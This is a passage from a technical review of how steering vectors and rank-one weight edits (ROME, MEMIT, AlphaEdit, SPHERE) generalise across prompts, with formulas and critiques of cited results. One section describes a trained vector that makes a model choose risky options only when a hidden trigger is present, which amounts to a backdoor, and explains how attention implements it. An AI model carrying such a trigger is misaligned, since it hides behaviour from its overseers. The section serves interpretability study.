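| The subject matter or format | Parts of v that came from the training prompts have unwanted effects | Derive v again from prompts in another format and compare the effects |

If normalisation made the output depend only on the activation's direction, doubling the activation would halve its Jacobian.

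### Opposite effects within one dataset

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how much these effects vary in two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They used contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality and opinions. For each question, they recorded the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Call this difference m. They repeated the measurement at seven strengths λ from −1.5 to 1.5, and defined *steerability* as the slope of the best-fitting line. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, this is

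$$\frac{\sum_\lambda \lambda\, m(\lambda)}{\sum_\lambda \lambda^2}.$$

For a short vector, the slope equals g(x)ᵀv, so steerability directly measures the number that has to agree between contexts.

The slope varied widely between questions within every dataset. For some questions it was negative, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer. Tan and colleagues call these questions *anti-steerable*. In several datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable.

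The multiple-choice format makes this test harder because the matching answer is A in some questions and B in others. A successful vector has to raise the logit of A after some prompts and of B after others, so later layers must combine the vector with information about which letter stands for which answer. Suppose the vector changes m by b through the behaviour, and also biases the model toward the letter A by an amount a in every context. The total effect on m is b + a when A is the matching answer and b − a when B is. If a is larger than b, half of the questions are anti-steerable.

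Tan and colleagues found such letter preferences, favouring different letters in different datasets, although they had balanced the letters in the training examples. They also found preferences for "yes" or "no". Together, these preferences explained much of the variation in some datasets but little in others. Balancing the examples removes the average difference between the letters from v, but later layers can still turn the rest of v into a push towards one letter.

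### New instructions in the prompt

To test transfer, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, in the system message or the user's message. They then applied vectors derived without these instructions or with the opposite ones. Across datasets, the rank correlation between steerability on the original prompts and steerability on the changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen.

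So behaviours that were easy to steer mostly stayed easy to steer. But a rank correlation doesn't measure how much of the effect survived, since it would be 1 even if every vector lost half its strength. On average the vectors became weaker, especially in Qwen. The change of context was also fairly mild, because every prompt was still a multiple-choice question.

A vector from context A may do badly in context B because it is the wrong vector, or because no difference of means would do well there. To tell these apart, Tan and colleagues compared it with a vector derived in context B:

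$$s_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{\text{steerability in B of the vector from A}}{\text{steerability in B of the vector from B}}.$$

This ratio tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two contexts. Its rank correlation with the difference in m was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. These correlations are weak, but the pattern is inconvenient for steering, because people usually steer a model towards something it would not do otherwise.

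Behaviours that were easier to steer in one model tended to be easier to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 on the changed ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But both models answered the same questions, so the correlation could come from the wording of the questions as well as from similar representations of the behaviours.

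The Jacobian condition suggests that good transfer shows only that the response along one vector is stable. The response in other directions could still vary a great deal. They argue for a broader conclusion, that success on unfamiliar prompts would support a direction that works everywhere, whereas success on familiar prompts supports only local linearity.

### Agreement among the training examples

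Braun looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the examples used to build each vector. He used 36 of these behaviour datasets with Llama 2-7B-Chat, building each vector from 250 pairs of examples and testing it on 500 questions. About a third of all test questions were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

For each pair i, let Δ_i be the activation with the matching answer minus the activation with the other answer. The steering vector s is the average of the Δ_i. Braun measured *directional agreement* as the average cosine between Δ_i and s. Datasets with higher agreement had higher steerability, larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions, and all three rank correlations were statistically significant. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) report the same relationships in a shorter paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors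 in Language Models*.

The lengths of the vectors indicate how much the examples agree. In the most steerable datasets, a typical Δ_i is about twice as long as s, and in the least steerable it is more than four times as long. Since s is the average of the Δ_i, the average of Δ_iᵀs has to equal ‖s‖². If c_i is the cosine between Δ_i and s, it follows that

$$\frac{\sum_i \|\Delta_i\|\,c_i}{\sum_i \|\Delta_i\|} = \frac{\|s\|}{\text{average } \|\Delta_i\|}.$$

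The left side is an average cosine in which longer differences count for more. It is therefore about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable. Even for behaviours that respond well, the vector points roughly 60 degrees away from the change in an individual example.

To see why this could make steering unreliable, write Δ_i = s + e_i, where e_i is specific to one example. The effect of s in that context is

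$$g_i^\top s = g_i^\top \Delta_i - g_i^\top e_i.$$

The vector s may not produce the right answer even if Δ_i would, because s lacks e_i. This missing part is about 1.7 times as long as s in the most steerable datasets and at least 3.9 times as long in the least steerable ones, so leaving it out can change the sign of the effect even if later layers don't respond to it strongly.

Collecting more examples would not help much. Most vectors computed from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the same vector computed from 500 pairs. The average difference is well estimated, but it poorly describes the differences for individual pairs.

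The link between agreement and effect size is partly due to the length of s. Braun added s at full length, and s is short where the examples disagree because they cancel each other. A shorter vector should have a smaller effect even if the model responds equally well to its direction. The share of anti-steerable questions is better evidence because, to first order, the length of s cannot change the sign of its effect.

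Letters could also lower the measured agreement. If the matching answer is A in half of the pairs and B in the other half, every Δ_i contains the difference between the two letters, but its sign varies, so it cancels in s. If this letter difference is √3 times as long as s and at right angles to it, the average cosine between Δ_i and s is 0.5 even when the examples agree perfectly about the behaviour. Subtracting the letter difference from each Δ_i before measuring agreement would show how much disagreement is left.

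### Separation along the steering vector

Braun found a second predictor by projecting the examples onto the line through the two means. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions on this line of the examples with and without the behaviour, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances, then the separation is

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}.$$

Datasets with a higher d′ also had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. In the least steerable datasets, the two groups of activations overlapped considerably, so a vector that moves one group's average onto the other's leaves many activations where both groups are common.

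Even in these datasets, the groups hardly overlapped when Braun projected them onto directions that linear classifiers had learned. This doesn't show that the model encodes the behaviour linearly and that the difference of means merely misses the right direction, because he trained the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations he projected. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points, however they are labelled. Testing whether such a direction exists requires activations outside the training set.

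Evidence from newer models is less direct. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tests whether geometry predicts how strongly a researcher must add a sparse autoencoder direction to steer the model. Directions with many close neighbours in the autoencoder's dictionary tended to need less strength. The rank correlation was −0.29 across 88 directions in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and −0.55 across 73 directions in the 9-billion-parameter version. In a model with a different architecture, it was −0.19 at one layer and −0.22 at another, across 300 directions.

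The consistent sign makes it plausible that geometry predicts steerability in models other than Llama 2, but the experiment measured neighbour density, while Braun measured agreement between examples. The experiment also concerns how strongly a direction must be applied, and a direction that works at low strength may still fail in a new context.

### Why different directions can have the same effect

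Different ways of finding a steering vector for the same behaviour can give different vectors, which suggests that not every behaviour has exactly one right direction. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer letter, an instruction and five worked examples. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same dataset ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet no kind of prompt was clearly best, and every kind left 29 to 43% of test questions anti-steerable. If one kind of vector worked well on a dataset, the others usually did too, with correlations often above 0.8.

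*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) explains this with the Jacobian. Two vectors v and v′ have the same first-order effect at x if

$$J(x)\,(v' - v) = 0,$$

that is, if their difference lies in the Jacobian's null space, the set of changes to which the output does not respond. If the Jacobian has rank r, this null space has d − r dimensions. The paper concludes that most of activation space consists of such directions, so that nobody can recover a unique steering vector from the model's behaviour.

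The size of the null space depends on which outputs matter. Few directions in the residual stream are likely to leave every logit unchanged. But if only the difference between two logits matters, the rank is 1, so in a model of width 4,096 the null space has 4,095 dimensions. Many vectors can then produce the same answer, as in a concept cone, though their side effects may differ.

The null space also changes with x. A vector v′ that matches the effect of v on one logit difference across 250 prompts has to satisfy at most 250 conditions, which leaves at least 3,846 of the 4,096 dimensions free. The vectors v and v′ can therefore have the same effect on every training prompt but opposite effects on a new one.

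*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studies how models draw conclusions from facts scattered through their fine-tuning data. In one task, the training data gives distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, and the test asks which city it is, along with other questions about it. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B with LoRA can teach it to answer. Wang and colleagues found that a single steering vector, trained on the same data and added only where the code name occurs, works as well or better.

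The obvious vector for this task is the average activation for the real city's name minus the activation for its code name. This vector also works well in early layers. For a similar task in which code names stand for Python functions, Wang and colleagues found that such vectors had very low cosine similarity with the trained ones. Trained vectors for the same function also had low cosine similarity with each other when the training runs used different random seeds.

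Low cosines are to be expected if training fixes only part of a vector. Suppose each trained vector consists of a part that produces the effect, which is the same in every run, and a random part without any effect that is three times as long. The random parts of two runs are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions, so the cosine between the two vectors is about

$$\frac{1}{1 + 3^2} = 0.1,$$

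even though they do exactly the same thing. A low cosine between two steering vectors is therefore weak evidence that they represent different concepts. The experiment is also good evidence that a vector can transfer from geography exercises to general questions about a city without resembling the difference between natural activations.

Vectors with the same average performance can still have different effects in a given context. The effects of Braun's seven vectors were much less consistent across individual questions than across datasets, and some were negatively correlated. This suggests that averaging vectors could improve reliability. To first order, the average of two vectors has the average of their effects. If each vector fails on a third of questions, and their effects are uncorrelated across questions and normally distributed with the same mean and spread, averaging the two would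 reduce failures to about 27% of questions.

### One vector with two effects

Later layers can respond differently to the same vector because of other tokens in the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a vector for a task in which the model should choose risky options if the prompt contains a trigger and safe options otherwise. They added it at the last token of every prompt, whether or not the trigger was there. It still produced risky choices only after the trigger, with almost perfect accuracy on new questions of the same kind. (Neither this vector nor LoRA taught the model to report that it had such a trigger, so this kind of transfer failed.)

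Attention offers an explanation. An attention head decides how much the last token draws on an earlier token j by comparing a query, computed from the last token's activation, with a key k_j, computed from the earlier one. Leaving normalisation aside, adding v changes the comparison by

$$(W_Q v)^\top k_j,$$

where W_Q is the head's query matrix. If the trigger's key points in the same direction as W_Qv, the vector makes the last token draw more information from the trigger. Without a trigger in the prompt, there is no such key, and the vector has little effect through this route. In support of this, the trigger stopped working when Wang and colleagues put the unsteered model's queries back at the last token in all layers. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

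The same steering vector could have different effects in two prompts even if their last-token activations are identical, because the earlier tokens differ.

### Overlap between robot tasks

The overlap between the subspaces that two tasks use may also predict transfer. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The researchers used successful and failed attempts at one task to compute a matrix that shrinks activations along directions typical of failure. They multiplied the model's activations by this matrix, then used the same matrix on other tasks.

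To measure overlap, they first summarised the activations from failed attempts with a matrix called a *conceptor*,

$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1},$$

where R is the covariance of the activations and α is a constant. It keeps directions of high variance and shrinks the rest. The overlap of a source task with a target task is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(C_{\mathrm{source}}\,C_{\mathrm{target}})}{\mathrm{tr}(C_{\mathrm{source}}^2)}.$$

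This overlap had a correlation with the gain in success rate of 0.30 across ten LIBERO tasks and 0.49 across seven RoboCasa tasks. The overlap between successful attempts had no clear relationship with the gain.

These results are only suggestive. Overlap accounts for about 9% and 24% of the variation in gains. The reported p-values are calculated as if every pair of tasks were independent, but ten tasks produce 90 ordered pairs, and each task appears in 18 of them. In the second set, the matrix from one task, setting up a coffee mug, gave the best transfer to five of the six other tasks. Something about that source task may matter more than how much each pair overlaps.

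In their main results, Miao and colleagues report that the robot completes one of the LIBERO tasks in 80% of attempts without steering, but they list a transfer gain of 67 percentage points for the same task. The largest possible gain from 80% is 20 points, so either the transfer experiment used a different baseline or one of the figures is wrong. The results also may not apply to adding a vector in a language model, because the edit multiplies activations by a matrix.

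### Computing the vector from the prompt

If the right steering vector depends on the context, a second network could produce it from the context. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a *hypernetwork*, a network whose output sets part of another network's computation. It takes an instruction such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" and produces a steering vector. One version takes only the instruction as input, so it gives the same vector for every user prompt. Another also takes the text of the user's prompt, and a third takes the steered model's activations on that prompt.

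They trained each version on about 16,000 instructions from *AxBench* and scored the answers on its scale from 0 to 2. All the user prompts in the test were new. Some of the instructions had occurred in training ("known") and others had not ("new"):

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, known | Gemma-2-2B, new | Gemma-2-9B, known | Gemma-2-9B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
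| Best separately trained vector | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| Hypernetwork, instruction only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| Hypernetwork, with prompt text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| Hypernetwork, with activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

The columns for known instructions are the closest test of transfer between contexts, because only the user's prompt is new. In those columns, access to the model's activations raised the score by 45% in both models. For new instructions, the gain was 63% in the smaller model and 48% in the larger one. Putting the instruction in the prompt works about as well for known instructions and better for new ones.

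The comparison supports adapting the vector to the context, but does not show why it helps. The version that reads activations has extra attention modules, so some of the gain may come from a more capable network. The hypernetwork also starts as a copy of the steered model without its last layers, so it could work out part of a good reply itself and put that information into the vector. To check this, researchers could apply the vector computed for one user prompt to another prompt with the same instruction.

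Sun and colleagues report that vectors for the same instruction stay similar across user prompts. The hypernetwork therefore seems to adjust a common vector rather than create a new one each time. It produces only one vector per prompt and adds it at every token, so the edit cannot adapt to individual tokens in the reply.

### Learning a map instead of a vector

Another approach is to learn a map that sends each activation to its edited version. Braun describes the choice between vectors and maps as a trade-off. A single vector may be too simple to represent the right change, while a flexible map can fit the training examples and fail on others. For example, a map that uses a full matrix on activations with 4,096 entries has about 17 million numbers to learn, but 250 pairs of activations provide only about 1 million equations.

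*Transport maps* reduce this problem by matching whole distributions. If the activations without and with a behaviour follow normal distributions with means μ₋ and μ₊ and covariances Σ₋ and Σ₊, the map that turns one distribution into the other with the least average squared movement is

$$T(x) = \mu_+ + A(x - \mu_-), \qquad A = \Sigma_-^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_-^{1/2}\,\Sigma_+\,\Sigma_-^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma_-^{-1/2}.$$

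If the covariances are equal, A is the identity matrix and T simply adds the difference of means. Otherwise, the change depends on x.

Matching distributions is not always enough to produce the intended edit. If the aim is to advance every weekday by one, the activations form the same circle before and after the edit, so the best transport map does not move them. A map trained on matched pairs, such as Monday with Tuesday and Friday with Saturday, could learn the right rotation.

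Such a map may transfer worse than a vector in one respect. If a new context shifts all activations by c, a steering vector still adds the same change. The change made by a map of the form T(x) = Ax + b grows by

$$(A - I)\,c.$$

For a rotation by a seventh of a turn, this extra change is 0.87 times as long as c. Gupta and colleagues' figures for weekdays in web text imply that a typical sentence shifts the circle by about 0.6 of its radius. If the shift lies in the circle's plane, the rotated activation misses the intended day by more than half the gap between neighbouring days. Rotating around the shifted circle's centre would avoid this error, but finding that centre requires activations for several weekdays in the new sentence.

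## Which prompts a weight edit reaches

A change ΔW to a weight matrix, unlike a steering vector, affects some prompts much more than others. Researchers mostly use such edits to change single facts, for example to make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. Whether the edit also changes the model's answers to reworded questions, or to questions about other landmarks, depends on the geometry of the activations that enter the edited matrix.

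### A rank-one edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced *ROME* (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. A feedforward sublayer has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. ROME treats the second matrix, W, as a memory that returns the *value* Wk for each *key* k. These keys are unrelated to the keys in attention.

To find where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's embeddings and then patched the original activations back in, one at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation, at layer 15 and the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of them. ROME therefore edits a middle layer and takes its key from that token:

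1. Put 50 short random texts in front of the subject and average the keys at its last token. This gives k\*.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer, while keeping its predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the original ones.
3. Change W so that k\* returns v\*, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

The third step has an exact solution. Let r = v\* − Wk\* be the change needed at k\*. The best ΔW has rank one, so we can write it as ruᵀ with uᵀk\* = 1. Any other key k then receives the change (uᵀk)r. Over ordinary text, the average squared length of this change is

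$$\|r\|^2\, u^\top C u, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}[k k^\top].$$

C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia. Minimising uᵀCu subject to uᵀk\* = 1 gives u = C⁻¹k\*/(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), and the change at k is

$$\Delta W\,k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\; r.$$

Call this fraction the edit's *reach* at k. Suppose keys have only two entries, with C = diag(100, 1) and k\* = (10, 1). The reach is then (0.1k₁ + k₂)/2:

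| Key | Cosine with k\* | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 1 | 100% |
| (10, 0.5) | 0.999 | 75% |
| (10, 2) | 0.995 | 150% |
| (10, −1) | 0.98 | 0% |
| (0, 1) | 0.10 | 50% |

Cosine similarity is a poor guide to which prompts the edit reaches in this example, because the first entry is large in most keys and makes them look alike. C⁻¹ scales that entry down. Dividing each entry by its typical size (10 and 1) turns k\* into (1, 1) and (10, −1) into (1, −1), which are at right angles. This rescaling is called *whitening*.

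A paraphrase therefore receives most of the edit only if its key also matches k\* in directions where keys vary little. Rewording the text after the subject doesn't change the key, because a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle stands in downtown" have the same key at "Needle". Words before the subject change the key, which is why ROME averages it over random preceding texts. A prompt about the Space Needle's height that begins the same way also has the same key, so it receives the edit just as strongly, and only the choice of v\* can keep its answer unchanged.

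For unrelated prompts, the formula gives a root-mean-square reach of 1/√(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). If k\* is typical of ordinary text, k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* roughly equals the number of entries in a key. Keys in Llama-3-8B have 14,336 entries, so the typical reach is about 0.8%.

### Subjects that share an edit

Even when reach averages 0.8%, it can be close to 100% for some pairs of subjects. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, calculated the reach between 128 subjects in 11 models. Most values were close to zero, but every layer had some large exceptions. Within a model family, values were closer to zero in larger models. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, most whitened keys were nearly perpendicular to each other, but the original keys were not. Keys that look similar can therefore still be edited separately, as in the two-entry example.

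The exceptions include "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky", with a reach above 0.95 at layer 0 of four models. According to Hu and colleagues, changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer also changes Bukovsky's to French. They found a similar overlap between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", even though these come from different companies. The names in each pair probably end in the same token, which is a simpler explanation than Hu and colleagues' view that such pairs are related in meaning. At layer 0, the key has passed through only one attention sublayer and may contain little about the rest of the name. ROME edits middle layers, where this kind of overlap should be less common.

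### Paraphrases and facts that follow

Meng and colleagues built *CounterFact*, a dataset of 21,919 false facts, to test these edits. Each comes with paraphrases and with prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true. The paraphrase score is the share of paraphrases for which the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The neighbour score is the share of neighbouring prompts for which it still gives the old answer the higher probability.

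With one edit at a time, ROME's paraphrase score was 96.4% in GPT-2 XL and 99.1% in GPT-J. The neighbour score fell only from 78.1% to 75.4% in GPT-2 XL and from 83.0% to 78.9% in GPT-J. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL gave a paraphrase score of 87.9% but cut the neighbour score to 40.4%. Despite ROME's high paraphrase score in GPT-2 XL, the new answer led the old one by only 62.7 percentage points on paraphrases, compared with 97.9 on the edited prompt. The edit could be reaching paraphrases only partly, or later layers could be responding differently to the same value, as they can with a steering vector.

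There is much less evidence about facts that follow from an edit. If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, it should also be in France. A question about its country has the key that the edit targets, but whether the model answers "France" depends on what later layers do with v\*. A question that starts from another subject has a different key, so the edit should hardly reach it. This fits Meng and colleagues' observation that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs its own edit.

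CounterFact's closest measure is *consistency*, which compares the words in generated text about the subject with those in texts about subjects that really have the new property. Because it compares only words, text can score well without drawing the right conclusions. ROME raised consistency from 31.9 to 41.9 in GPT-2 XL. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, for example, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine.

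Later measurements also conflict. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that confining edits to directions in which ordinary keys have little component raised consistency in Llama-3-8B from 24.1 to 32.4. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the same code and measured 3.6 before editing and 3.4 after. Their paraphrase score of 93.4% was close to the original 94.2%, but they could not find the cause of the difference in consistency.

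### Many edits to the same matrix

A reach of 0.8% hardly matters for one edit, but the changes add up. If each edit shifts an unrelated value by 0.8% of r, and r has the same length each time but points in unrelated directions, the total shift grows with the square root of the number of edits. It reaches 8% of a full edit after 100 edits and 84% after 10,000. Hu and colleagues describe the growth as linear, which would require the shifts to point the same way. The square-root estimate may be too low, because edited keys all come from the ends of names and are probably more alike than keys from ordinary text.

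Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, made 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100 and tested all of them at the end. Besides AlphaEdit, they used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each batch over several layers. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B in percent:

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
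|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| MEMIT, early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT, norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT, both (ENCORE) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| AlphaEdit, early stopping | 88.4 | 82.1 | 56.5 |

The scores only compare two answers, so a model that ranked them at random would get about 50% in every column. MEMIT's paraphrase score of 49.3% therefore probably means that the edits have ruined the model, even though it is well above the unedited model's roughly 11%.

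Early stopping ends the search for v\* as soon as the new answer is the most likely one after every random text. This should shorten r and so reduce the change at every other key. Early stopping raised AlphaEdit's paraphrase score by almost 19 points.

### Growing weights and activations

Gupta and colleagues also found that the norms of the edited matrices in Llama-3-8B grew throughout the sequence of edits. After 10,000 edits, the norms had doubled with AlphaEdit and grown more than tenfold with MEMIT. To see how this affected activations, the researchers ran the model on 30,000 Wikipedia passages, added up the norms of all sublayer outputs and calculated each sublayer's share. The feedforward sublayer at layer 8 accounted for 1% of the total before editing, 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together accounted for 85%.

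They call this "importance hacking", because the edited layers write vectors so long that they dominate the residual stream. The norm of a matrix understates the effect because it counts all input directions equally, while the output depends on the directions that keys use. With AlphaEdit, the matrix norms only doubled, but layer 8's output must have grown more than sevenfold unless other outputs shrank.

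But larger weights do not always produce longer activations. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that ROME edits increased the norm of the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL but made activations shorter. Importance hacking may therefore explain the damage in Llama-3-8B without being a general cause of failure.

ENCORE, Gupta and colleagues' own method, combines early stopping with a penalty on the size of ΔW. It kept the average score on six general tasks close to the original through all 10,000 edits. For a single edit, the penalty replaces C in the reach formula with C + λI, if we measure reach relative to the change at k\*. In the two-entry example with λ = 1, reach rises from 75% to 83% at (10, 0.5) and from 0% to 33% at (10, −1). The penalty keeps ΔW small but makes the edit less selective. This trade-off was small in Llama-2-7B, where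 the penalty raised MEMIT's paraphrase score from 64.7% to 81.3% and lowered its neighbour score from 61.0% to 59.7%. In Llama-3-8B, both scores rose, probably because MEMIT alone had done so much damage.

### Edits in directions that ordinary keys hardly use

AlphaEdit tries to make the reach at ordinary keys exactly zero. Fang and colleagues compute C from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and let P project onto the directions in which these keys have no component. For a single edit, their solution gives a reach of

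$$\frac{k_*^\top P\,k}{1 + k_*^\top P\,k_*}.$$

If Pk = 0 for every ordinary key k, the edit changes none of their values. But the edit has an effect only if k\* has a nonzero component Pk\*, and it reaches a paraphrase only if the paraphrase's key shares that component.

In practice, such directions hardly exist. A hundred thousand keys with 14,336 entries each would normally span the whole space. Activations can also spread over nearly every available direction, as the effective rank of the residual stream showed. Fang and colleagues therefore treat every eigenvalue of C below 0.01 as zero. Ordinary keys still have small components in the directions this allows, so the guarantee that old facts stay unchanged is only approximate.

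After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the neighbour score had fallen from 89.5% to 67.9%, which is still much better than MEMIT's 51.6%. The increase in layer 8's share of the norm is further evidence of leakage, because an exact projection would have left the outputs on ordinary Wikipedia text almost unchanged. Leaks can also compound, since a small change at layer 4 alters the keys at layers 5 to 8.

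Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 edits and found that performance was stable up to 3,000 but declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also reduced accuracy on general benchmarks and disrupted refusals. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, 2,000 edits gave a paraphrase score of 87.0%, but the neighbour score fell from 85.1% to 60.0%. Results were uneven in newer model families, which they attribute to the method's assumptions about how a model arranges its weights and splits text into tokens. If the code picks the wrong token for the subject, k\* is wrong and the edit reaches the wrong prompts.

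### Keeping the weights spread out

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, look at the geometry of the weights instead of the keys. The points on their sphere are the rows of W, each scaled to length 1, not activations. If ŵᵢ is a scaled row, the *hyperspherical energy* is

$$\sum_{i \ne j} \|\hat w_i - \hat w_j\|^{-s}, \qquad s > 0,$$

which is low when the rows are spread evenly and high when they cluster. Over 5,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with six methods, sharp changes in this energy coincided with drops in editing performance.

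They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a large change in energy implies a large change in the outputs for old facts. But stable energy doesn't guarantee that old facts survive, because rotating all the rows together can change every output while leaving the energy unchanged.

Their method, SPHERE, finds the leading directions U of the original rows and removes all or part of the edit along them:

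$$\Delta W' = \Delta W\,(I - \alpha\,U U^\top).$$

This moves the edit into input directions to which W responds weakly. Ordinary keys may still have large components in these directions, which contribute little to the output of W but do affect the output of ΔW'. Ruling this out requires the covariance of the keys. In their main tests, Liu and colleagues apply SPHERE on top of AlphaEdit, so the combined edit depends on both the weights and the keys.

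A paraphrase counts as correct here only if the new answer is the model's top prediction, so the scores are much lower than the earlier ones. After 15,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, the paraphrase score was 1.7% with AlphaEdit alone and 32.1% with SPHERE. Accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell from 18.1% before editing to 0.6% with AlphaEdit alone and 5.0% with SPHERE, so both methods lost most of these facts. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, the paraphrase scores were much closer, at 81.3% and 84.7%. How many edits a model can absorb therefore depends heavily on the facts, and CounterFact is especially demanding because all its new facts are false.

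Another way to limit interference is to rescale each new edit using statistics from all the edits so far. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that do this for both the keys and the gradients that determine the new values. Dividing each entry by its running standard deviation resembles whitening but ignores correlations between entries. Two of these methods stayed effective through 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but performance collapsed without the rescaling.

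The same later edits also worked better when they followed the earlier edits than when the sequence started halfway through. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the statistics, which are estimated better after more edits. They prove that updates stay bounded in size and become nearly perpendicular to each other if the distribution of gradients shifts less and less as editing continues. They cannot observe this distribution directly, but their running estimates of it did stabilize. If the explanation is right, many edits need not degrade a model, but a sudden change in the kind of facts being edited could make the old statistics misleading.
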